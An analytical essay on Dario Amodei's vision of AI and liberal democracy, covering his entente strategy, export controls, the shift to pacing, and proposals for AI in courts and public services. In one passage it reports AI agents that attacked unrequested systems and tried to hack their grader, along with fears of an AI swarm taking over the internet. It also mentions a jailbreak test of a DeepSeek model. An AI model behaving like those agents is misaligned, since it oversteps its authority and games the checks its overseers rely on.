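# Dario Amodei's vision of AI and liberal democracy

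## The essay, its author and its terms

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how the world might look if advanced AI arrives and nearly everything about it goes right. The title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan about people living among benevolent machines. The essay's five subjects are biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. On peace and governance, Amodei argues that a coalition of democracies should gain an advantage in AI, and that AI could then weaken dictatorships and make democracies fairer.

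Amodei has returned to the subject several times since, most recently in November 2026. Some critics fear the race for an advantage more than they fear the dictators. Others ask how his plans would affect self-government, in which citizens set the agenda, make or authorise the decisions, and can overturn them. A state whose offices are quick, fair and competent can still have very little self-government.

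### A biologist who sells AI

Amodei started out as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls hoping to find better treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and moving into AI in 2014 because he had come to believe it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. This history is probably part of why the 2024 essay puts medicine first and gives it the most careful argument.

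Amodei worked at Google Brain, an AI research group, and then at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research and helped to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020. In a 2025 conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he explained that he and some colleagues had left because they had become convinced that AI systems get better at all sorts of mental tasks when developers give them more data and computing power. They thought such a consequential technology needed to be built carefully, and they did not believe that OpenAI's leaders took this seriously. Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

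Anthropic sells access to its AI model, Claude. Businesses account for about 80% of revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and customers increasingly pay based on how much they use. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The shares began trading on 19 November, and the company's market value was $1.75 trillion after the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

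Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must weigh its shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the share sale, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the seven founders together control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

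Amodei, who describes what AI could do for democracy, also runs one of the firms that stand to profit if governments believe him. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that critics have accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. This does not make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to look harder at advice that coincides with his company's interest. For example, he supports export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad) on security grounds, and they also hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic.

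### Why he wrote about the good outcome

By 2024 some people had concluded from Amodei's warnings that he was a pessimist, which he denies. In the essay he gives four reasons for having said so little about AI's benefits. First, market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas effort could change the size of the risks. Second, AI companies that praise AI sound like propagandists. Third, he dislikes technology leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, the few people who described radically better futures tended to write like science fiction authors, which put most readers off.

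Amodei wrote the essay anyway because he thinks that fear alone will not sustain people through a long effort, and that they need a picture of what the effort is for. The political part describes a best case that he wants people to work towards, and he says repeatedly that it will not come about by default. He has professional experience in biology and neuroscience, and calls himself an informed amateur in development economics. He claims no expertise in politics, and hopes that specialists in international relations and other fields will write something better.

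### What "powerful AI" means

Amodei avoids the common term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and weighed down by hype. He writes of "powerful AI", by which he means a system, probably similar in form to today's language models, with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
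- It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including browsing the internet, ordering materials, making videos and giving people instructions.
- It can take on a task of hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
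- The copies can work on separate tasks, or together as people do in an organisation.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". At the Council on Foreign Relations he described this as a country of genius remote workers, able to do any job that a person can do at a screen but still limited by the physical world. He was 70 or 80 percent confident that such systems would arrive within two to four years.

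Amodei thought in 2024 that powerful AI might come as early as 2026, but his forecasts concern the five to ten years after it arrives. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still described it as in the future, and likely if the existing trend lasted another year or two. His political hopes therefore have no calendar date, and nobody can yet judge whether they were right. The definition of powerful AI has since become something like a business plan. Franzen found that Anthropic's filing states an ambition to develop Claude into millions of autonomous collaborators that handle assignments lasting weeks.

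Amodei's image of the country has also changed. In 2024 its inhabitants were chiefly scientists. By June 2026 he was imagining 100 million inhabitants, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence work. The image, first used to convey a quantity of talent, had come to represent national power, though it leaves open who would command that power. The 2024 essay also sets aside the possibility that people would lose control of AI systems, which would then act against human intentions in ways people could no longer correct. Amodei discusses that possibility in his writing on risk, but in this essay he assumes an AI that does not want to break laws or harm people.

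### How much does being smarter help?

Amodei borrows from economics to consider what such a system would do to the world. In economics, the return on adding more of one input depends on the supply of the others. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as one such input and asking, for each task, how much extra intelligence would help, how soon, and what else would then limit progress. He rejects both the view that the system would solve every problem within days and the view that it would add very little because missing data and social habits hold progress back anyway.

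He names five such obstacles. The outside world moves at its own speed, so an experiment on living cells can't go faster than the cells do. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose among the many theories. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even an enormous increase in computing power extends forecasts only slightly. People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Physical laws are the hardest limit because they can't be broken. The other four obstacles may weaken over time, because a clever enough system can find ways around them, such as a new experimental method or a better way to run clinical trials.

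Amodei's method works best for biology, where readers can dispute his numbers but can see how he uses each one. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that talent is scarce. Some discoveries also came decades later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If the shortage is of talent, millions of AI biologists might raise the rate of discovery tenfold. They could not easily raise it a hundredfold, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. He therefore forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

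Amodei acknowledges that the same method yields much less in politics. He thinks AI will by its nature favour health, but sees "no strong reason" to think it will do the same for democracy and peace. A dictatorship, unlike a tumour, can acquire powerful AI of its own. He also expects AI to improve propaganda and surveillance, which are if anything the autocrat's tools. The value of intelligence to one side therefore depends on how much the other side has, so his case for democracy requires democracies to be ahead in AI, while his case for curing cancer requires no such lead.

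Amodei's list of obstacles has no separate entry for those that ought to stay. In medicine, constraints from humans are often friction, such as a slow approval procedure. In a democracy, the need to win people's consent is also a constraint from humans, but it is the whole point of the system. Amodei is aware of this in places. When he imagines "AI finance ministers" for poor countries, he asks how governments could adopt them without losing self-determination, and he does not think governments should hand their economic policy to an AI planner even if it could do the job.

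Amodei's confidence falls from one subject to the next. He calls the acceleration of biology his basic prediction. On development, he is optimistic about delivering medicines and hopeful "though not confident" about economic growth, and he describes growth of 20% a year in poor countries as a dream scenario. He considers the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He calls his ideas for improving courts, public debate and government services somewhat vague, and says they may be "unrealistically utopian". The political part of the essay is therefore not a prophecy. A reasonable objection is that he recommends large and risky measures for an outcome that he thinks may well not happen. He would answer that the alternative, dictatorship armed with powerful AI, is worse than the risk.

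### Democracy, autocracy and some failed hopes

Amodei uses the words "democracy" and "autocracy" without defining them. In a liberal democracy, in the usual sense, voters elect their rulers and can remove them, and law and individual rights limit the rulers' power. In an autocracy, citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections, though other kinds of elections may be held. A society can have some elements of liberal democracy without the others. British Hong Kong had independent courts but, for most of its history, no elected legislature, while elected majorities elsewhere have violated rights. Much of Amodei's plan for existing democracies concerns fairer courts and better services, which mainly serve law and rights.

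Amodei's doubts about democracy's prospects rest partly on recent history. In a 1989 article and a 1992 book, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that the world might have reached "the end of history". He meant that the long argument over the best form of government was finished in principle, because liberal democracy had outlasted fascism and communism and no rival idea of comparable appeal remained. Amodei remarks only that liberal democracy's final triumph has not happened yet. Fukuyama could reply that his thesis concerned ideas, and that a coup or a stolen election does not refute it. That reply hardly matters for Amodei's purposes, since he cares about who actually holds power.

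American policymakers of the early 2000s expected free trade to liberalise China as it grew richer. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and grew much richer but did not liberalise as they had hoped, and Amodei now sees the world heading for a second Cold War. Many observers also concluded that the internet was bad for dictators after protesters organised through social media during the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010 and spread across the Middle East and North Africa. Amodei finds it plausible that the internet instead gives authoritarian rulers the advantage.

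Amodei spends about a sentence on each of these cases. They show that wealth and information do not reliably produce democracy, but they do not rule out some effect. His argument depends on that possibility, because his own reasons for hope are similar to the hopes that failed. He expects healthier and better-off people to want democracy more, and he expects free information to undermine dictators. He qualifies both expectations, saying that the link between quality of life and democracy has held "to at least some extent" and that information undermines dictators only where they cannot censor it. He still hopes for the outcome Fukuyama envisioned, the lasting success of liberal democracy, and calls it an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up.

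Amodei sounds surer at the end of the essay than in its political section. He argues that simple intuitions about fairness and autonomy, when people follow them through, lead to the rule of law and democracy, and that humanity was already headed there, at least as a "statistical tendency". This seems to conflict with his conclusion that AI does not inherently promote democracy. The two claims can both be true if the tendency lies in people and their moral arguments rather than in the technology, but then it is less obvious why AI would get people there sooner, as he suggests it could.

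### Later texts

Most of what Amodei has published on the subject since 2024 is about dangers and rules:

- **January 2026:** *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on risks; in it, The Decoder reports, he rules out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda by democracies.
- **June 2026:** *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on binding safety tests, civil liberties and a coalition of democracies.
- **September 2026:** *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which introduces pacing, his proposal to slow gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up.
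- **25 November 2026:** a post on X, quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, urging society to "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".
- **30 November 2026:** *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for legislation and the first steps that Anthropic has taken towards them.

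## The case for a coalition of democracies that leads in AI

The plan that those later texts revise takes up only three paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei fears that dictators with powerful AI could overpower the democracies and tighten their hold on their own people, so he wants democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. His "current guess" at how to do this is an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI, meaning that its best systems would be some time ahead of any rival's, and would use the lead to spread democracy. (An entente is an understanding between states. The best-known one joined France, Russia and Britain before the First World War.)

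### The plan of 2024

The plan runs roughly in this order:

1. The coalition secures the supply chain for AI, above all advanced chips and the machines that make them.
2. It scales quickly, which means training larger models with more computing power.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making machines.
4. It uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
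5. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy.
6. Its growing support isolates its worst adversaries, until they would do better to accept the bargain too. They would stop competing with the democracies, and in return they would receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

In an interview about the contest with China, Amodei told *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, why he considers chips so important (Schneider, 2025). He argued that someone who obtains a trained model has only that model, while someone with enough chips can keep making new ones. He accepted that China would probably catch up in chip-making within 10 to 15 years, but thought this would be too late to matter because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

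Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. Under the programme, the United States offered other countries research reactors, nuclear fuel and training in return for promises to use them only for peaceful purposes. The programme led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check such promises. Most participating countries never built a bomb, but India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water.

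Amodei calls his plan only "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, and the conditions for joining are different. Eisenhower asked countries for promises about reactors but not about elections, so Iran under the Shah could join as easily as Belgium. Amodei's coalition would ask members to help promote democracy, which could threaten an autocrat's hold on power.

On the other hand, AI may be easier to share safely than reactors. The coalition could keep its models on its own computers and rent out access to them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that even China could rent AI this way to develop cancer drugs or produce energy more efficiently, while the supplier blocked requests about hydrogen bombs or ways of finding nuclear submarines. But the supplier could also cut off a customer entirely, so a country that ran its hospitals and tax offices on rented AI would be wary of opposing the supplier, even if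 its own voters wanted it to.

If the plan works, it would bring the "eternal 1991" that Amodei hopes for, in which the democracies permanently have no rival of comparable strength. The plan requires only a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", which democracies "may be able to parlay" into a durable one. He says little about how they would do this. The coalition might become too large to challenge, or AI might help build better AI, which would extend the leader's advantage. In 2024 he expected AI to improve itself in this way, but thought the effect would be smaller than people imagine.

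### What has to be true

The plan depends on a number of premises, and it is in trouble if any of them fails:

- A lead of a year or two has to give decisive power. By Amodei's own account intelligence is only one input among several, and an army also needs factories, raw materials and time to build things.
- The coalition has to be able to keep its lead. It must stop smugglers from supplying chips and spies from stealing models. Amodei told ChinaTalk that protecting the best models from foreign states for two years would be "quite challenging", though possible with help from the US government and from the models themselves.
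- Rivals who fall behind have to bargain. They might instead race harder, attack while they still can, or put up with being poorer. In Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT researcher Max Tegmark calls the result a suicide race, in which every side loses if any side finishes.
- Other countries have to want the benefits more than they dislike the conditions.
- Developers have to keep control of systems that they are building in a hurry.
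- The coalition has to hold together, and its members have to remain democracies.

Amodei's 2024 essay gives the last premise the least attention. Whoever governs the coalition's strongest members controls its coercive power, and voters can elect someone who has no intention of giving that power up. Amodei says the plan requires close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick. Citizens' only role in this part of the plan is to elect those governments.

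### The RAND paper and its relatives

A footnote in the essay says that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute, that sets out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title. The closest match is probably *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an intelligence and defence agenda for AI. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, published it in December 2024. Philip Zelikow and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, whom Hoover introduced as RAND's president. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which also lists the paper among its research. Amodei later thanked Cuéllar and Matheny for comments on drafts of his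 June 2026 essay.

In a piece on Carnegie's site, Zelikow and colleagues, much like Amodei, urge the United States to work with allies "to secure democratic advantage in the domain of frontier AI". But they are mainly concerned with defence, and want governments to prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. They leave aside how the American military should itself use AI, so they don't cover most of the "stick" in Amodei's strategy.

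The Hoover Institution's summary of *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* lists three circles of international cooperation: the core members of a defensive coalition, the producers of AI, and everyone else who is worried about the risks. The circle of AI producers could presumably include China, which Amodei treated only as an adversary to outdo in his 2024 plan. The summary also calls for governments to be able to judge for themselves the dangers of powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, before anyone deploys them.

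RAND's later publications don't endorse the entente. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six archetypal strategies and complain that few people are working on a comprehensive one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the United States resilient enough to avoid disaster whichever way the technology develops, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

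RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) challenges Amodei's first premise. It argues that American security circles are preparing for a sprint to a finish line, when the real contest is a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. If that is right, having the best model a year early is much less valuable than Amodei assumes in proposing the entente.

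### A lead as time to be careful

Amodei also argues for a lead on safety grounds. If the United States and China were level, he told ChinaTalk, each would have good economic and military reasons to keep pushing ahead. Opponents of American safety laws say that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down, and Amodei considers this "absolutely correct". But if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead.

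This calculation is for a leader that stops for six months while its rival continues at its usual pace. A leader that worked at half speed for a year would lose just as much of its lead, because it would make six months' progress while its rival made twelve.

This is also how Amodei reconciles his support for export controls with his fear of a race. A country can increase its lead by going faster, which leaves less time to be careful, or by using export controls to hold its rival back, which does not. He still expected to need "some amount of acceleration", and he admitted that the whole approach might be futile.

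I think the weak point is easy to miss: a lead over China does not make anyone slow down.

An American company may be two years ahead of its Chinese rivals but only weeks ahead of the next American company. Amodei responds that one law can bind all the American companies, while no law binds both the United States and China. The lead over China is therefore useful only if a government, or all the leading companies together, decide to use it.

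Amodei also told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years isn't feasible, so he described a more modest outcome than an eternal 1991. "The plan isn't just like, crush our adversaries," he said, and he doubted that crushing them would work anyway. He expected countries to eventually need some form of international governance for AI, and he hoped the United States would negotiate it from a position of strength.

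Amodei had little hope of an early agreement. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, and that rival superpowers would stop only if they saw compelling evidence that AI threatened them both. He told people who wanted a pause that their first task should be to find such evidence.

### Two pictures of 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic published its own version of the argument. *2028* (2026) describes two ways the contest between the United States and China might stand in 2028.

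In the good scenario, the United States has tightened its export controls and curbed distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not get the new capabilities of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI. Their lead attracts partners and talented people, who help extend it.

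In the bad scenario, the US government has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster at home, sells cheap models and data centres abroad, and has hackers inside the critical infrastructure of most countries.

Anthropic repeats the safety argument and adds some evidence. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results of safety evaluations by 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common trick for bypassing safeguards, and the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This evidence is a good reason to care who is ahead, but it mostly concerns misuse by people and is little help in judging which country's developers would keep control of a much more capable system.

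Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from the choice of scenarios. Anthropic compares its preferred policies going well with the opposite policies going badly. It offers no third scenario in which the United States keeps its lead and uses it recklessly, or in which an American government uses AI against its own citizens. The good scenario would also benefit Anthropic greatly, since Chinese companies would have hardly any customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies".

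All the leading developers in that scenario are American. The coalition Amodei proposed in 2024 has become closer to an American lead, with allies as suppliers and customers. Voters in Japan or France might live under AI rules written by democracies, but they couldn't vote for the government in the best position to write those rules.

Like the RAND marathon paper, Anthropic rejects the idea that the AI race has a finish line. It also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster, but it still ranks model intelligence above domestic adoption, worldwide sales and political stability as a source of advantage.

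### Rules for the coalition

A month later, in the fifth section of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave the coalition some rules. He proposes six principles. Members would:

- share chips and chip-making machines with one another and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate their safety standards and their work against terrorists and other misusers of AI;
- spread the economic benefits, for instance by aligning their procedures for approving new drugs;
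- defend one another with AI and against it;
- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home;
- help one another through crises of employment.

The principle on repression partly fills the gap in the 2024 plan, because it restrains the coalition's members as well as their enemies. Amodei doesn't say what would happen to a member that broke it, which is a problem if that member controls most of the chips.

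He also loosens the requirements for joining. Under his 2024 proposal, countries would have had to support a strategy for promoting democracy. Now the coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit "less naturally aligned" countries that met its standards, until ideally the whole world had joined. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. None of the six principles requires elections, so a monarchy that followed them could perhaps qualify. That makes the coalition easier to enlarge, but its growth would no longer measure how many people govern themselves.

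Amodei still wants to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay outside the coalition. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. But he had told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years was unachievable, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage his coalition could expect.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a biological weapon designed with AI, or a failure to control an AI system, would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition. Amodei hopes that everyone will eventually join, but that would not help much if the danger came first.

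### From scaling quickly to pacing

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about speed. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Loss of control, which the 2024 essay had set aside, was now his main reason for revising the plan.

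His answer is pacing. Employees of AI companies had asked governments for the same thing in an open letter, which Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, discuss. Amodei proposes three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
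2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. This is much more than the six months he mentioned in 2025. The table applies his earlier arithmetic to the leads Anthropic hoped for in May and shows how many months would remain if the United States slowed down and China did not.

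| Lead at the start | After a 6-month delay | After a 12-month delay | After a 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| 12 months | 6 | 0 | 12 months behind |

A lead alone could therefore allow the delay Amodei wants only in the most favourable cases. Otherwise China has to slow down as well, either by agreement or because export controls force it to. Amodei is trying for both. In November he restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

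These two aims are hard to combine. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and notes that he had just told CBS News of his "hawkish position on China". Amodei could cite the Cold War, when the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while still restricting technology exports to it, but the two sides had roughly comparable nuclear forces when they negotiated those limits. Amodei is asking China to accept limits while his own side tries to stay ahead.

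Much of the 2024 plan survives. Democracies would still try to control the supply chain, deny chips to rivals, offer benefits and hope that adversaries eventually join. The plan no longer calls for scaling quickly. In June, mutual defence replaced military superiority, which is also absent from September's three steps. Authoritarian governments no longer have to give up competing before democracies will deal with them.

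Amodei also writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation. This gives citizens a role in a plan that had left them out, although two years, the interval between American congressional elections, is a short time for this.

Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In November he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The decision would be harder if building AI safely were possible but took longer than the democracies' lead allows.

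## The case that AI can improve democracies and weaken dictatorships

*Machines of Loving Grace* explains how AI could help people who live under dictators, then ends its discussion of governance by asking how democracies could become better than they are today. Amodei considers problems such as biased judges and long delays in benefits claims, which a lead in AI would not fix, even though it might protect democracies from their rivals. A democracy such as Norway could give its judges an AI assistant whichever country led in the technology, but Amodei's hopes for people in dictatorships assume that democracies already control the most powerful systems.

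### Fairer courts

Countries under the rule of law promise to treat everyone equally, and they keep the promise only in part. Amodei thinks AI could help them keep more of it. His argument about courts goes roughly like this:

1. The law aims to be impartial.
2. Many legal rules nevertheless call for judgement. American courts have had to decide whether a punishment was "cruel and unusual", or whether a book was "utterly without redeeming social importance".
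3. Human beings make these judgements, and often bring bias, favouritism or plain arbitrariness to them.
4. Ordinary software can't do the job instead. A smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically on a cryptocurrency network) can release a payment on a set date, but it can't tell whether the builder did decent work.
5. AI is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way".

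Amodei concludes that AI could make legal decisions more impartial. He does not want it to replace judges, but suggests that it could at least assist them. Most people who think about AI in courts worry that it will discriminate. He takes this worry seriously, but argues that a healthy democracy also has to use new technology to improve its institutions.

The conclusion does not follow directly from the fifth step, because a repeatable judgement need not be impartial. A model that always recommended an extra six months for defendants from one part of town would be repeatable. Amodei's answer is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Researchers could study how developers trained the model and then inspect its inner workings for hidden bias, which nobody can do with a judge. They could also run the same case through it twice, changing only the defendant's name. This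 seems to me the best part of the argument, though Amodei says only that a mature science of AI could "conceivably" provide such transparency. That transparency matters a great deal because a biased model could harm people in every courtroom that used it, rather than only those who came before one biased judge.

The second step is also harder than it looks, because some legal language is vague for a reason. The US Supreme Court used the phrase about "redeeming social importance" in an obscenity case in 1957. In 1973 it abandoned the test that had grown out of the phrase and left juries to judge obscenity partly by the standards of their own community. Since 1958 it has interpreted "cruel and unusual" according to society's "evolving standards of decency". Rules like these let the law change with the public's moral views. An AI could apply the current understanding consistently, but somebody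 would still have to decide when that understanding had changed. If the AI is only an aid, that decision formally remains the judge's, though a judge with a heavy caseload may just sign the AI's draft.

Amodei also suggests that AI could monitor courts and police for violations of fundamental rights, "making constitutions more self-enforcing". A right protects people only if somebody notices violations and somebody with authority acts on them. AI could help a lot with noticing. For example, police forces record far more body-camera footage than their supervisors could watch. But a police chief, a prosecutor or a court still has to act on what the footage shows, and quite often they already know about the violations.

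### Citizens who agree on more

In one short paragraph, Amodei suggests that AI could gather citizens' opinions, find common ground and help people compromise. He adds that better-informed citizens would obviously strengthen democratic institutions. He mentions early work by the Computational Democracy Project, some of it with Anthropic. The project maintains Polis, a tool that lets people write short statements about an issue and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that are popular in several groups.

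This can improve politics only if a fair amount of political conflict comes from ignorance, either of the facts or of what opponents want. Some of it surely does. An AI could read ten thousand submissions about a new road and find that most objectors would accept it if it ran behind the school, which the chair of a public meeting couldn't do. But landlords and tenants who disagree about rent control often understand each other well. An AI could look for a bargain between them, though one side would still have to give something up.

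An AI that informs people also needs their trust. In Walker's interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama said that the internet had been "all too successful" at spreading information and power, and had destroyed the common set of facts that people used to share. He finds it hard to imagine democracy working without such a set. AI could help rebuild it only if people of all parties believed what the AI told them. If each party had its own model, AI would add to their disagreements.

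### Services that people are already owed

Many government benefits and services are available to everyone in principle but work badly in practice, and worse in some places than others. Amodei lists health services, driving licences, taxes, social security and building code enforcement. He imagines a thoughtful AI "whose job is to give you everything you're legally entitled to" in terms you can understand, and which also helps you follow confusing rules.

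This would increase state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Amodei expects it to bring people closer to equality under the law and increase their respect for democratic government. In a footnote, he says that the average person, when asked about public institutions, probably thinks of the motor vehicle office, the tax authority or Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He believes bad experiences with them are a major cause of cynicism about government.

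I find this the most convincing of his domestic proposals. The legislature has already granted the benefit, so nobody has to win a new political argument. Claimants lack knowledge of the rules and the patience to fill in the forms, and AI could cheaply explain the rules and fill in the forms for them. American tax officials have long estimated that about one in five workers who qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to people on low wages, don't claim it.

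Still, full take-up would cost money, and some legislators may be happy with a form that puts people off. If everyone claimed, they might cut the benefit. An agency could also use AI to look for grounds to refuse claims. Higher take-up is less likely to reduce cynicism than to make government fairer, since people also distrust governments over wars and scandals, or because the other party won.

### A Popović in every pocket

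Amodei doubts that AI inherently favours democracy, but he thinks it may "structurally favor democracy everywhere" if democracies control the most powerful systems. Democratic governments could then win what he calls the information war by countering autocracies' propaganda, and perhaps by offering the world news and AI services that autocrats lack the technical ability to block or monitor. He doubts that democracies would need propaganda of their own.

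From there he expects change to come gradually, partly because he hopes better lives will raise demand for democracy. He says that people want more self-expression once their other needs are met, and that dictators thrive on fear and resentment. He also notes that good mental health, well-being and education are all associated with lower support for authoritarian leaders. These correlations don't establish that curing depression in a dictatorship would make its citizens rebel, and a ruler who provided the cure might become more popular.

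His other mechanism is information. He claims that repressive governments survive by denying people common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Every citizen may privately despise the ruler and still do nothing, because each believes the others are loyal or too frightened to join in.

Amodei cites Srđa Popović as someone who knew how to break this spell. Popović was a founder of Otpor, the Serbian student movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000. In one stunt, Otpor activists painted Milošević's face on a barrel and left it in a Belgrade shopping street with a bat. Passers-by paid a coin for a swing. The police couldn't find the organisers, so they hauled away the barrel while photographers took pictures. People in the street already knew that Milošević was unpopular, but they now saw that strangers would hit his image in public.

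Amodei suspects that greater intelligence would make someone much better at the kind of work Popović does. He imagines a superhumanly effective AI version of Popović "in everyone's pocket", which dictators could not block or censor. Dissidents everywhere could then call on a talent that is now very rare. He still expects a long fight and says victory is not assured.

However, an AI in everyone's pocket would talk to each person privately. It could tell a million people that their president had stolen an election, and each of them might still feel alone. To create common knowledge, it would have to help them do something that others could see, as Otpor did with the barrel. Serbia was also a fairly favourable case. Milošević still held elections that he could lose, and when crowds took over the parliament building in October 2000, most of the police did not try hard to stop them. Activists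 had skilfully courted the police for months beforehand, but such tactics would have been less effective against a government prepared to kill them all.

Dictators would also have AI, and a democratic lead would help only if it were in capabilities that could weaken their rule. An autocrat can read people's messages without the world's best model and can switch off the phone network without using AI.

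### Is intelligence what governments lack?

Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help in biology, but he hardly asks this about government. He mentions returns to intelligence only once in the political part of the essay, when he writes about Popović.

Amodei blames the late arrival of gene editing on a shortage of talent. Many improvements to government have also come decades late, but often because nobody could get them adopted, even though plenty of people had thought of them. This suggests that those delays came from a shortage of something other than intelligence.

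Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a largely admiring January 2025 reply to Amodei, objects that the bottleneck in fixing American health care and military procurement is political will. An AI might have creative ideas for fixing them, "but so too have many humans for decades". The article grants that AI will produce all sorts of good policy ideas, but calls it "an entirely separate question" whether they will matter in the political process.

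Legislatures already provide a small example. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that in 2023 Brazil passed the first law written entirely by AI, and that within about two years a fifth of state legislative staff in the United States were using AI. Legislatures already had enough draft laws before then. How staff use AI depends on whom they serve, and if they mainly use it to write down what party leaders or powerful interest groups want, they give up their own power.

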